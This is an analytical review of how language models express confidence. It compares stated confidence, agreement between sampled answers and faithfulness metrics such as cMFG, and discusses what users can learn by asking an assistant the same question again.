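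Coarse confidence figures limit discrimination because two answers with the same figure can't be ranked. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are at 95%, a quarter of all right-wrong pairs are tied. Coarseness also limits control over how many doubtful answers to discard. In the film-review test, discarding the least confident 23.6% left the remaining answers 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because all the answers at the next confidence value had to be discarded together.

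The Amazon researchers smoothed the confidence figures using the probability the model gave each possible digit, so a stated 95% came out slightly lower if the model had also given some probability to 85%. This produced 630 distinct values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy then required discarding only 28.1% of answers. But the average AUROC over four datasets barely rose, from 0.66 to 0.67. The finer scale gave users more cut-offs to choose from but added little information about which answers were right.

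A confidence figure can also distinguish well between easy and hard questions without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that had access to each question's difficulty but did not use the answer given. It was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, better than most real models achieve. Users could rely on such a figure to decide which questions to look up, but not to choose between the answers 1871 and 1878, because it would be the same for both.

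### Which signal predicts errors better

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) summarises earlier work in which stated confidence was often too high, changed with the wording of the prompt and was usually a worse guide to error than semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It cites a particularly clear failure from Xiong and colleagues (2023), in which a model could give one answer with 100% confidence and a different one with 95% when asked again.

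The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2026 still fit this history. On 842 questions, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for agreement among ten samples. The stated figures, which came from the five labels after recalibration, stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%. That kept the calibration error low but gave little information about individual answers. Agreement was about twice as good on resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates questions with high and low accuracy. Its total Brier score was also better, at 0.147 against 0.171.

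Podolak and Verma tested whether reasoning would change the result. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" and let it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.88 with the longest reasoning, which equaled the AUROC of semantic entropy computed from ten answers without reasoning.

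They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can just report, and that its stated confidence becomes reliable when it has written out alternatives and can summarise them. In the composer example, it might first write 1871, then recall a source that gives 1873 and fail to rule it out. The strongest support comes from the fact questions, where about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but hardly changed accuracy, which went from 51% to 53%. A second model that saw only the longest reasoning texts could also predict errors about as well as DeepSeek's own figures did.

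Models probably hold some usable information about their accuracy that they don't put into their stated confidence unless long reasoning or training brings it out. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on their models' internal states from before the first word of an answer. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated figures did, with a Brier score of 0.152, although they may have succeeded partly by recognising difficult kinds of question. Damani and colleagues also found that their trained model stayed fairly well calibrated, with an error of 0.09, when told to skip its analysis of uncertainty.

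The comparison is also less even than the matching scores make it look, because the two methods were predicting errors in different sets of answers. Semantic entropy was applied to answers produced without reasoning, of which only 37% were right, while reasoning raised accuracy to as much as 63%. When each method used about 220 tokens per question, semantic entropy still scored higher on mathematics, 0.86 to 0.73.

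Reasoning may also help stated confidence catch up with agreement between repeated answers as a guide to correctness, by making agreement less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. For each question, Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers would match. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so users would see fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of those would look like a consensus.

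### Combining the signals

Del and colleagues compared the signals in three mid-sized reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives average AUROC. "Both" is the plain average of the share of samples that agree and the mean confidence stated for the most common answer.

| Subject | One stated figure | Agreement, 8 samples | Mean of stated figures, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
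| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does worse than stated confidence, which is true when both use the same number of samples. But agreement among eight samples does better in every subject than the one stated figure a user sees with a single answer. More usefully, they find that combining both signals from two samples does better than using either signal alone from eight.

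The gain from combining sample agreement with stated confidence was largest in mathematics and with few samples, where the two signals ranked questions most differently. With only two samples, many questions tie on agreement, and stated confidence can break those ties. Disagreement between samples also flags some doubtful answers that the model stated with high confidence. The exact weighting of the two signals hardly mattered, which makes the result easier to trust.

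Other attempts to combine signals have done less well. Ding combined agreement, stated confidence and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The combination predicted correctness no better than agreement alone, although it cut the expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. With so few questions, the first result is very uncertain. Althoubi found that a learned mix of six signals, such as agreement and token probabilities, brought no improvement on new kinds of question. That study used the mix to pick the best answer from several, whereas Del and colleagues assessed whether the most common answer was right.

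### Frontier models in 2026

The best evidence for combining signals comes from mid-sized models, but 2026 results on stated confidence alone cover much stronger ones. *ConfidenceBench* reports accuracy and calibration for models from early 2026 and earlier. The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

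| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the strongest models' stated confidence clearly helps distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but has the same Brier score, because its confidence figures make up for the extra errors. Flash-Lite's figures are worse than stating the same confidence for every answer. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

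Discrimination doesn't always improve with model size or recency. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures it on up to 1,500 questions per model from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.81. The newer Opus 4.7 had 0.79, about the same as gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and GPT-5.4 had only 0.65.

### What each signal costs

Stating a confidence figure adds a few tokens to an answer, while measuring agreement requires several complete answers. The difference is modest for short answers. In the Amazon tests, asking for a confidence figure used 1.7 times the resources needed to get the label alone, and drawing four samples used four times as much. With only four samples, agreement was the weaker predictor, with an average AUROC of 0.57 against 0.66 for stated confidence.

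Sampling several answers takes more computing than stating a confidence figure, and the gap widens when a model reasons before answering. If the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, stating a figure might add ten tokens, but sampling nine more answers would add about 18,000. The samples can run at the same time, so the user needn't wait ten times as long, but the extra computing still costs money.

Podolak and Verma see a paradox here, because people like stated confidence for needing little compute, yet in their tests it became reliable only after long reasoning. This matters less for assistants that already reason at length to get the answer right, since stating their confidence then takes little extra compute. Training can also reduce the number of tokens needed. The RLCR model used 249 tokens per HotpotQA question with its uncertainty analysis and 113 without it, compared with 92 for the ordinarily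 trained model. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore took about 20 extra tokens per answer, not counting the compute used for training.

Developers can also sample many answers during training and teach the model to predict how much the answers agree, so that it needs to generate only one when a user asks. Without such training, the two-sample method that Del and colleagues recommend roughly doubles the computation per answer and raises AUROC by 6 to 13 points over a single stated confidence figure.

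## Whether the words match the model's own repeated answers

An assistant's stated confidence can be accurate and still disagree with the answers the model gives when asked again. Since 2024, researchers have measured how well a model's wording agrees with its repeated answers, mostly using a single score. This assumes that repeated answers are evidence of what the model believes. The assumption works when the answers vary with the model's doubt, but it can mislead when post-training has made them all alike.

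### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into separate claims and compare two numbers for each. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the response words it. Intrinsic confidence is the model's own confidence in the claim. For a response *R* to a question *Q* with claims *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A<sub>n</sub>*, faithfulness is one minus the average gap:

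$$F(R;Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

The score is 1 when every claim sounds exactly as certain as the model is. Hedging too much or too little lowers it.

To estimate intrinsic confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that don't contradict the claim. If eight of the 20 give a year other than 1871, the model's confidence in 1871 is 60%. This test is looser than the two-way entailment used in semantic entropy. "Honolulu, Hawaii" entails "Hawaii" but not the reverse, yet the two don't contradict each other, so a model that alternates between them counts as sure.

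Another language model makes both judgements. On contradictions, its confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the researchers' own labels. Decisiveness is harder to judge. The 2024 paper reported that its decisiveness scores generally agreed with a survey in which people gave probabilities for phrases such as "highly likely". But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings, compared with 0.67 for its own version.

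Yona and colleagues give two reasons for comparing a model's wording with its own confidence instead of with the truth. First, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which would be useless. Second, a model might have absorbed false claims from conspiracy channels and be very confident in them. To be calibrated, it would have to hedge those claims heavily, which would misrepresent its internal state. The score uses repeated answers to estimate how confident the model is.

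### Averaging over confidence levels

The plain average of the faithfulness score depends on how sure a model usually is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, and its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. A model whose answers are 90% consistent would score 0.9 without ever expressing doubt.

To remove this advantage, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and then average the bins. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that never hedges has a faithfulness of *v* on answers it holds with confidence *v*, so its cMFG is

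$$\int_0^1 v\,dv = 0.5.$$

This is why papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording gives no information about its confidence. A model that sounds completely sure or completely unsure at random also scores 0.5.

However, other uninformative habits score higher. Suppose a model words every claim so that it sounds 50% likely. The gap between 50% and the model's true confidence averages 0.25 over the whole range, so the model's cMFG is 0.75. Sounding 80% sure of everything gives 0.66. A model with a cMFG of 0.7 may therefore have learned when to hedge, or it may just hedge more. Telling these apart requires another measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

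### Results from 2024 to 2025

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, the models didn't hedge at all and had a cMFG of 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge raised the scores a little. Gemini Ultra scored highest, with 0.70 on one of the two sets, but nearly all the other scores stayed below 0.60. Even in two of the best runs, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence.

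These scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer, which were about 1% of the total with the plain prompt and 10% with a request to hedge. The models therefore got no credit for saying "I don't know", which is the clearest way to express doubt.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Without a request to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each combination of model and dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, but these figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the prompts after seeing the results. They also generated the 20 further answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random, so an answer that the model would almost never give can count as much as a common one.

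Their own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write a system prompt for the assistant. The most effective version tells the assistant that it is keenly aware of its own uncertainty, and lists hedges with the probability that each conveys. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure people and works, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to 0.74. The list of hedges alone raised both to about 0.69, so telling the models that they were self-aware accounted for the smaller part of the gain. Always expressing 50% confidence would also score 0.75, so the scores don't establish how much the models learned about when to hedge. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from a simple request to hedge, but they may have had reasons other than faithfulness.

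In the same study, Liu and colleagues report that methods for matching confidence to the truth can greatly reduce faithfulness. With one of them, SAR, the cMFG of GPT-4o mini on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13. They conclude that factual calibration alone does not make a model's wording faithful. This is probably true, but the drop is weak evidence for it. SAR estimates uncertainty from an answer's tokens without rewording the answer, so it seems to have changed only the confidence figure used in the comparison. A score of 0.13 is also suspiciously low. At confidence *v*, the gap can't exceed the larger of *v* and 1 − *v*, so a model that makes one claim per answer can score below 0.25 only if some bins are empty, as some presumably were here.

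### Training a model to hedge by its own samples

Fine-tuning has produced larger gains than prompting. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and checked how many of the other nine contradicted each answer. They chose a hedge to match the resulting confidence, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" above 90%. They then had another language model work the hedge into the answer and trained the original model on the results, without needing to know which answers were right.

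The cMFG of three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 on new PopQA questions. The largest model scored almost as well on two other question sets it had not been trained on. Its answer distribution hardly changed, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the question set. These results are better than those from prompting, but only the top scores exceed what a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

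A model trained this way behaves like the varying and hedged assistant in the composer example. In six conversations out of ten, it would say that 1871 is likely, and in three, that 1873 is unlikely. In the other one, it would say "It is impossible that he was born in 1878", because the scheme uses "impossible" for any confidence of 10% or less.

Real outputs have the same problem. When asked who directed a film, the 13-billion-parameter model could reply, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." More than half of its PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Most readers would take such a sentence as a denial and wonder why the assistant had mentioned the name. It still scores well because the words and the samples both indicate very low confidence.

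### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Decisiveness depends on how people usually understand a hedge. A model that said "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure would score badly, but a regular user could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use each hedge consistently, even if not in the usual sense. They used 13 models and 11 datasets, and for each hedge calculated a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it.

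Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence on new questions fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Across datasets, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its hedges meant in one kind of task could be quite wrong about them in another. The averages for different hedges were also close together, which makes it hard to tell one level of confidence from another.

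Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but the ranking also included sentences without any hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, whether a sentence has a hedge matters more than which hedge it has.

Stable averages can also result from a lack of variation. If repeated answers always agreed, every hedge would have an average confidence of 100% in every dataset, and users would learn nothing from the hedges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors in the study, but its hedges were also among the least spread out, so its answers may have agreed most of the time. Liu and Cohan checked that confidence generally covered the full range from 0 to 1 in each task, but a few varied answers are enough to produce that range.

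### One answer for the whole distribution

A hedge describes only the model's confidence in the answer it gives. "The birth year is 1873, but I'm only about 30% sure" is faithful but omits 1871, to which the model assigns twice the probability. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) ask whether one text can describe the whole answer distribution. For the composer, such a text might read "Most likely 1871, possibly 1873, with a small chance of 1878".

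Their ideal summary *S* contains exactly as much information about the model's next answer *B* as a set of sampled answers *A*<sup>(1:*N*)</sup> does:

$$I(S;B) = I(A^{(1:N)};B),$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. To test a summary, the researchers draw a new answer, hide one word and have a second language model predict it twice, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. The closer the two predictions are, the better the summary. If the new answer is "He was born in" followed by a hidden year, the samples should lead to predictions spread over all three years, while a summary that only mentions 1871 would lead to almost all the probability on that year.

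This metric, called SelfReflect, scored a good summary higher than one that left out some possibilities in 94% of cases. A language model rating the summaries directly favoured the good one in only 48%. Kirchhof and colleagues then used the metric to test several ways of producing summaries. Even strong reasoning models struggled to describe their own distributions unaided, but drawing samples first and then summarising them worked. The samples therefore contain information that models don't readily put into a single answer. Like other uses of repeated answers, though, sampling first requires extra computation, and if every sample gives 1871, the most faithful summary is also just "1871".

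### Scoring the four assistants

The composer example shows how much the faithfulness score depends on variation. The underlying belief is still 60% for 1871, 30% for 1873 and 10% for 1878. Suppose readers take a stated percentage at face value and treat an unhedged answer as 100% certain.

| Assistant | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence, from repeated answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
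| Fixed and flat | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Varying and hedged | 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed and hedged | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Varying and flat | 1 | 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 | 0.46 on average |

The last figure averages 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, weighted by how often the assistant gives each year.

The fixed and flat assistant gets a perfect score, although it is wrong on 40% of such questions and never expresses doubt. The fixed and hedged assistant gives the same answers with exactly the right confidence, and loses 0.4 for hedging. The Brier score ranks the hedged assistant above the flat one.

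The ranking of the other two depends on which answer is scored. Yona and colleagues score the answer the model gives at temperature zero and use random samples only to measure confidence. The scored answer would then always be 1871, so the varying and flat assistant would get 0.6, the same as the fixed and hedged one.

A developer could raise the varying and flat assistant's score without changing how it words each answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the answer 1871 more common, which raises average faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.65. As the temperature approaches zero, the score approaches 1, but users can no longer detect the assistant's uncertainty by asking again, and the flat wording doesn't reveal it either.

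The problem is that 20 identical answers make the model look certain when it isn't. If the intrinsic confidence were 60%, as the example assumes, the formula would work correctly, giving the fixed and hedged assistant 1.0 and the fixed and flat one 0.6.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. The researchers asked two reasoning models where a character in a story would look for a logbook that someone else had moved. One of them, QwQ-32B, gave the wrong place after three short steps of reasoning. When the researchers sampled those steps again, the results always agreed, so the model's intrinsic confidence was 100%. Its wording was more cautious, with a decisiveness of 0.67, so its faithfulness was also 0.67. Its faithfulness would have been 1 if it had stated the same wrong answer without any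 caution.

Training on repeated answers has the same weakness. If Eikema's method started from a model that always says 1871, all ten samples would agree and the method would label the year "certain" in its training data. Training would then produce the fixed and flat assistant, whereas the RLCR reward favours the fixed and hedged one. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

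### Empty confidence levels

The binning in cMFG is meant to stop a model from scoring well just because its confidence is usually high. It fails when a model's samples always agree, because every answer falls in the top bin and the other nine are empty.

Suppose the two fixed assistants answer many questions like the composer one. Their scores then depend on whether the evaluator leaves out the empty bins, counts each as zero, or counts each as 0.5, but the flat assistant scores higher under each of these three options. Leaving out the empty bins gives the flat assistant 1.0 and the hedged one 0.6. Counting them as zero gives 0.10 and 0.06, and counting them as 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.51.

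Gani and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence is always between 60% and 100% can score well below 1 on cMFG, depending on how the evaluator fills the empty bins. Their alternative, cMFG*, puts the same number of answers in every bin and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. This works when the model's confidence covers a narrow range, but if its confidence is the same for every answer, all the widths are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

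The new version's baseline also varies between models. A model that never hedges scores the midpoint of its own confidence range, which is 0.8 if the range is 60% to 100%. A cMFG* of 0.75 could therefore be good for one model and poor for another.

Partial collapse causes a different problem for ordinary cMFG. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 90% of the questions, and the other 10% are spread over the nine lower bins. The unanimous questions then make up only a tenth of the score. The model could hedge perfectly on the few questions where its answers vary, answer the rest without hedging, and score close to 1 however many of those unhedged answers were wrong.

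### Measuring confidence inside the model

Yona and colleagues note that their definition also allows other measures of intrinsic confidence, including ones based on a model's internal representations. If such a measure gave 60% for the composer, it would rank the two fixed assistants correctly.

Token probabilities can't help much if training has made the model repeat itself, because a model that produces 1871 nearly every time at a temperature of 1 must give it nearly all the probability. They do show finer differences than a small sample can. A model that gives 1871 a probability of 97% will produce 20 identical answers about 54% of the time, and its token probabilities would reveal the remaining 3%. But including that 3% only raises the fixed and hedged assistant's score from 0.60 to 0.63. Token probabilities would recover the full 60% if the model's beliefs were intact and only a low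 temperature had fixed its answer.

Token probabilities also apply to one wording of an answer, not to its meaning. Liu and colleagues tried the probability of the whole answer and the model's own probability that its answer was true. On PopQA, these gave cMFG scores from 0.01 to 0.53. Most were below 0.25, so empty bins probably distorted them. The paper also defines the first measure as one minus the answer's probability, which would measure doubt. So the poor results are not strong evidence against token probabilities in general.

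Gani and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they applied three measures of confidence to the same reasoning texts:

- Sampling consistency keeps the reasoning up to a given step, draws ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.
- DeepConf looks at the five most likely tokens at each point and gives a higher figure the more one of them dominates.
- RCC takes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, uses its hidden states to decide which ones count, and carries some of the confidence over from earlier steps.

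The measures differ even on whether models hedge too much or too little. Measured by RCC, the models usually understated their confidence, with wording that was less confident than the model in 65% of cases and more confident in 27%. DeepConf gave 54% and 31%. Sampling consistency, which is based on repeated samples, showed no clear tendency, at 46% and 45%.

For one legal question, the wording of the reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.57. Measured confidence was 0.68 with DeepConf, 0.73 with RCC and 0.88 with sampling, and faithfulness ranged from 0.87 down to 0.62, although the text and the answer were the same each time.

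DeepConf agreed best with the wording, with a rank correlation with decisiveness of 0.63 across whole reasoning texts, compared with 0.10 for sampling. This doesn't show that it best measures belief, because, as Gani and colleagues point out, it follows the surface of the text. A hesitant passage may have less predictable words than a firm one. The scale is also partly arbitrary, because the researchers divide the raw figure by eight and cap it at 1. With a different divisor, the same texts could appear to hedge too much or too little.

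RCC uses hidden states, but it still combines token probabilities, so it would also give a high figure for a model that was sure of every token. The highest cMFG* in the paper's tables, 0.91, belongs to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, where its average RCC confidence was 0.94 and its decisiveness was 0.97. The paper gives no accuracy for this test, but a model of that size probably gets most of these problems wrong. A version trained further on reasoning texts had a decisiveness of 0.75, and its cMFG* fell to 0.78. Gani and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of faithfulness, but the more cautious wording may well have been closer to the model's real chance of being right.

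Ghosh and colleagues use probes that predict from a model's internal states whether an answer will be correct. Such a probe could give a lower figure even when every sample agrees. If it gave 60% for the composer, the assistant that hedges a fixed answer would get a perfect score. But a probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates accuracy, so comparing the wording with its estimate mostly tests calibration. In the conspiracy example, the probe could give low figures for claims the model repeats consistently, because those claims are often false. The score would then reward the model for hedging them, which Yona and colleagues wanted to avoid.

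Training the probe to predict agreement between samples would avoid this, but it would still have the original problem, because a probe trained on a model that always answers 1871 would learn to report 100%. A developer could instead train the probe on samples from before post-training. Its figures would then describe the earlier model, and the developer would still need to show that the assistant has the same uncertainty.

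## What users see of repeated answers, and what they conclude from them

The faithfulness score uses about 20 extra answers to the same question, but a user normally gets one. To find out whether an assistant's answers vary, the user has to ask again or use a product that shows several answers at once.

### Products that show several answers

Few products show users several answers to the same prompt. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, name Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, as the one exception among commercial assistants. In 2023, each Bard reply came with a "view other drafts" button. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts* (2023), the button opened three responses to the same prompt. Someone who wanted a composer's birth year could have compared the dates without typing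 the question again.

Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more variety to drafts* (2023) reports that in April 2023 Google made Bard's drafts "more distinct from each other" to help with creative work. Google did not offer the drafts as a sign of doubt, and the added variety makes them worse evidence about facts. If Google got that variety by changing how it sampled, the differences between drafts would overstate the model's uncertainty, much as a high temperature does.

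Later, Bard sometimes showed two drafts side by side and asked which one the user preferred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts*. Users could then see a disagreement without clicking, but being asked for a preference wouldn't help most people tell which of two birth years is right.

Public comparison sites also show two answers, but usually from different models. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes compar:IA, a French government site where visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. If the two models give different birth years for the same person, at least one is wrong, but neither is necessarily uncertain, because each might give the same year every time it is asked.

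### How often people ask again

People rarely seem to repeat a request. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts user messages by how they relate to the previous task. In its data, 2.9% retried or revised that task and 2.3% asked for a new variation, while 57% extended or built on it. The paper interprets this as a sign that users rarely need to retry, but it could equally mean that they don't notice when an answer is wrong.

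*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds many more retries in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. It classifies 26.5% of user messages as retries with feedback on the last attempt and 4.8% as retries without feedback. Much of the gap between the two papers probably comes from their definitions, since a request to shorten an essay could count as a retry with feedback in one and as an extension in the other. Retries without feedback, the category closest to simply asking again, make up about 6.5% of follow-up messages. Neither paper gives a separate rate for factual questions.

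Users who do repeat a question may be confused by the first reply rather than testing the assistant. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched 84,000 conversations about money and health for prompts that closely resembled an earlier one, and treated them as a sign that the conversation was going badly. In the financial conversations, complex research tasks had about twice the odds of a repeated prompt. A confused user who repeats a question may still notice by accident that a date has changed.

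Users question answers in words far more often. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that a user could check. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The rate varied widely between conversations, and among those with at least five such replies, the top tenth had rates above 70%.

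When a user asks "Are you sure?", the model's reply depends partly on its first answer and the user's doubt, so it isn't a fresh answer to the original question. If the model switches from 1871 to 1873, the cause may be real uncertainty or just a tendency to give way when challenged.

People will use a button that offers other answers. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp assistant with 96 users and a "Get Better Answer" button. Pressing it and reading the results made up 23% of regular users' activity with the service's buttons and menus. One-time users also pressed the button but never opened the alternatives. The button's name suggests that the next answer will be better, so a user who gets a different date for an event may well discard the first one instead of doubting both.

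The researchers judged about 9% of a sample of answers unacceptable, mostly because they were inaccurate or out of date. Even with the button, users didn't correct the assistant, rephrase the question or request another answer in nearly two-thirds of these cases.

### What asking again would reveal

Suppose a user asks the varying and flat assistant the composer question in two separate conversations. The answers match if both are 1871, both are 1873 or both are 1878, which happens 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, so the user sees a disagreement 54% of the time. If the user asks in three conversations, all three answers agree 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 24% of the time.

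The table shows the chance that every answer agrees, both in this case and for a varying assistant that is surer of its answer, giving one year 90% of the time and another 10%.

| Times asked | Varying, 60%, 30% and 10% | Varying, 90% and 10% | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 24% | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 5% | 53% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 100% |

A few repetitions carry some information if the assistant varies its answers. A user who asks twice is three times as likely to get two different answers when the assistant is less certain (54% against 18%), and a user who asks three times is three times as likely to get three identical answers when it is more certain. After either result, a user who began with no idea which kind of question this was could be about 75% confident of the kind. Asking a fixed assistant again gives the user no information.

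Agreement between answers is also weaker evidence of the truth than people might expect. On the composer question, a single answer from the varying assistant is right 46% of the time. When three answers agree, the shared answer is right only about 56% of the time. It is usually 1871, which has a 60% chance of being correct however often the assistant repeats it. When two answers differ, one of them is right 80% of the time. The user can't tell which, but has a good reason to look it up.

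To estimate how confident the model is, a user would need far more patience. The number of answers needed to have a 95% chance of estimating the 60% share within ten points is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92.$$

The fixed and hedged assistant gives the same 60% in its first reply.

These figures assume that each answer is a new, independent draw, which may not be true. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that a response cache can return a stored answer when a question is repeated. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, compar:IA randomly either generated a new answer or replayed an old one. If an assistant used stored answers for half of all repeated questions, two replies to the composer question would disagree 27% of the time instead of 54%. The extra agreement would come from the cache and would not be evidence about the model.

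A replayed answer appears all at once instead of word by word, and this makes people judge it less favorably. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it was replayed. Visitors also called the replayed text incorrect more often. People who compare repeated answers may therefore be reacting partly to how the answers appear on the screen.

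Even when the answers are fresh, the user has to find the difference that matters. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT each of 20 questions twice, then rephrased the question or asked whether the answer was correct. Among the 60 pairs of replies they compared, the most common difference was only in wording. Other pairs gave the same main answer with different supporting details. A user who asks again will often get the same answer in quite different words, and could easily miss a changed year among them.

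Developers can see much more, because a program can ask a question a hundred times and group the answers by meaning. Users can see some of this variation by comparing answers with each other. If 30 students each ask the varying and flat assistant about the composer, about 18 will get 1871, nine 1873 and three 1878. No student has reason to doubt their own answer until they compare, and then the assistant's uncertainty is obvious. If the class uses the fixed and flat assistant instead, all 30 get 1871. Comparing answers will then probably make them more confident, although the chance of error is still 40%.

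### Passages that agree or disagree

For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues recruited 252 people and showed each one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT had written one passage that correctly named the United Kingdom and another that wrongly named Germany. The researchers edited and paraphrased these so they could give each person a known mix of right and wrong passages. Participants answered the question before reading and could not search for information.

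The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer after reading, among those whose first answer was different. The AI's answer is the one given in all or most of the passages a person read.

| Passages read | Started wrong, AI's answer right | Started right, AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agree | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agree | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
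| Three, with one that disagrees | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Of the 57 people who read nothing that contradicted the AI's answer, 54 adopted it, including 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer and read only wrong passages. When one of three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 people adopted the majority answer. The counts exclude people who read one right and one wrong passage, since they had no majority to follow.

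Extra passages that agreed made little difference. A single passage persuaded 14 of 15 people and two or three matching ones persuaded 40 of 42, so agreement could hardly have increased reliance further. Disagreement had the main effect, making people more willing to keep their own answer.

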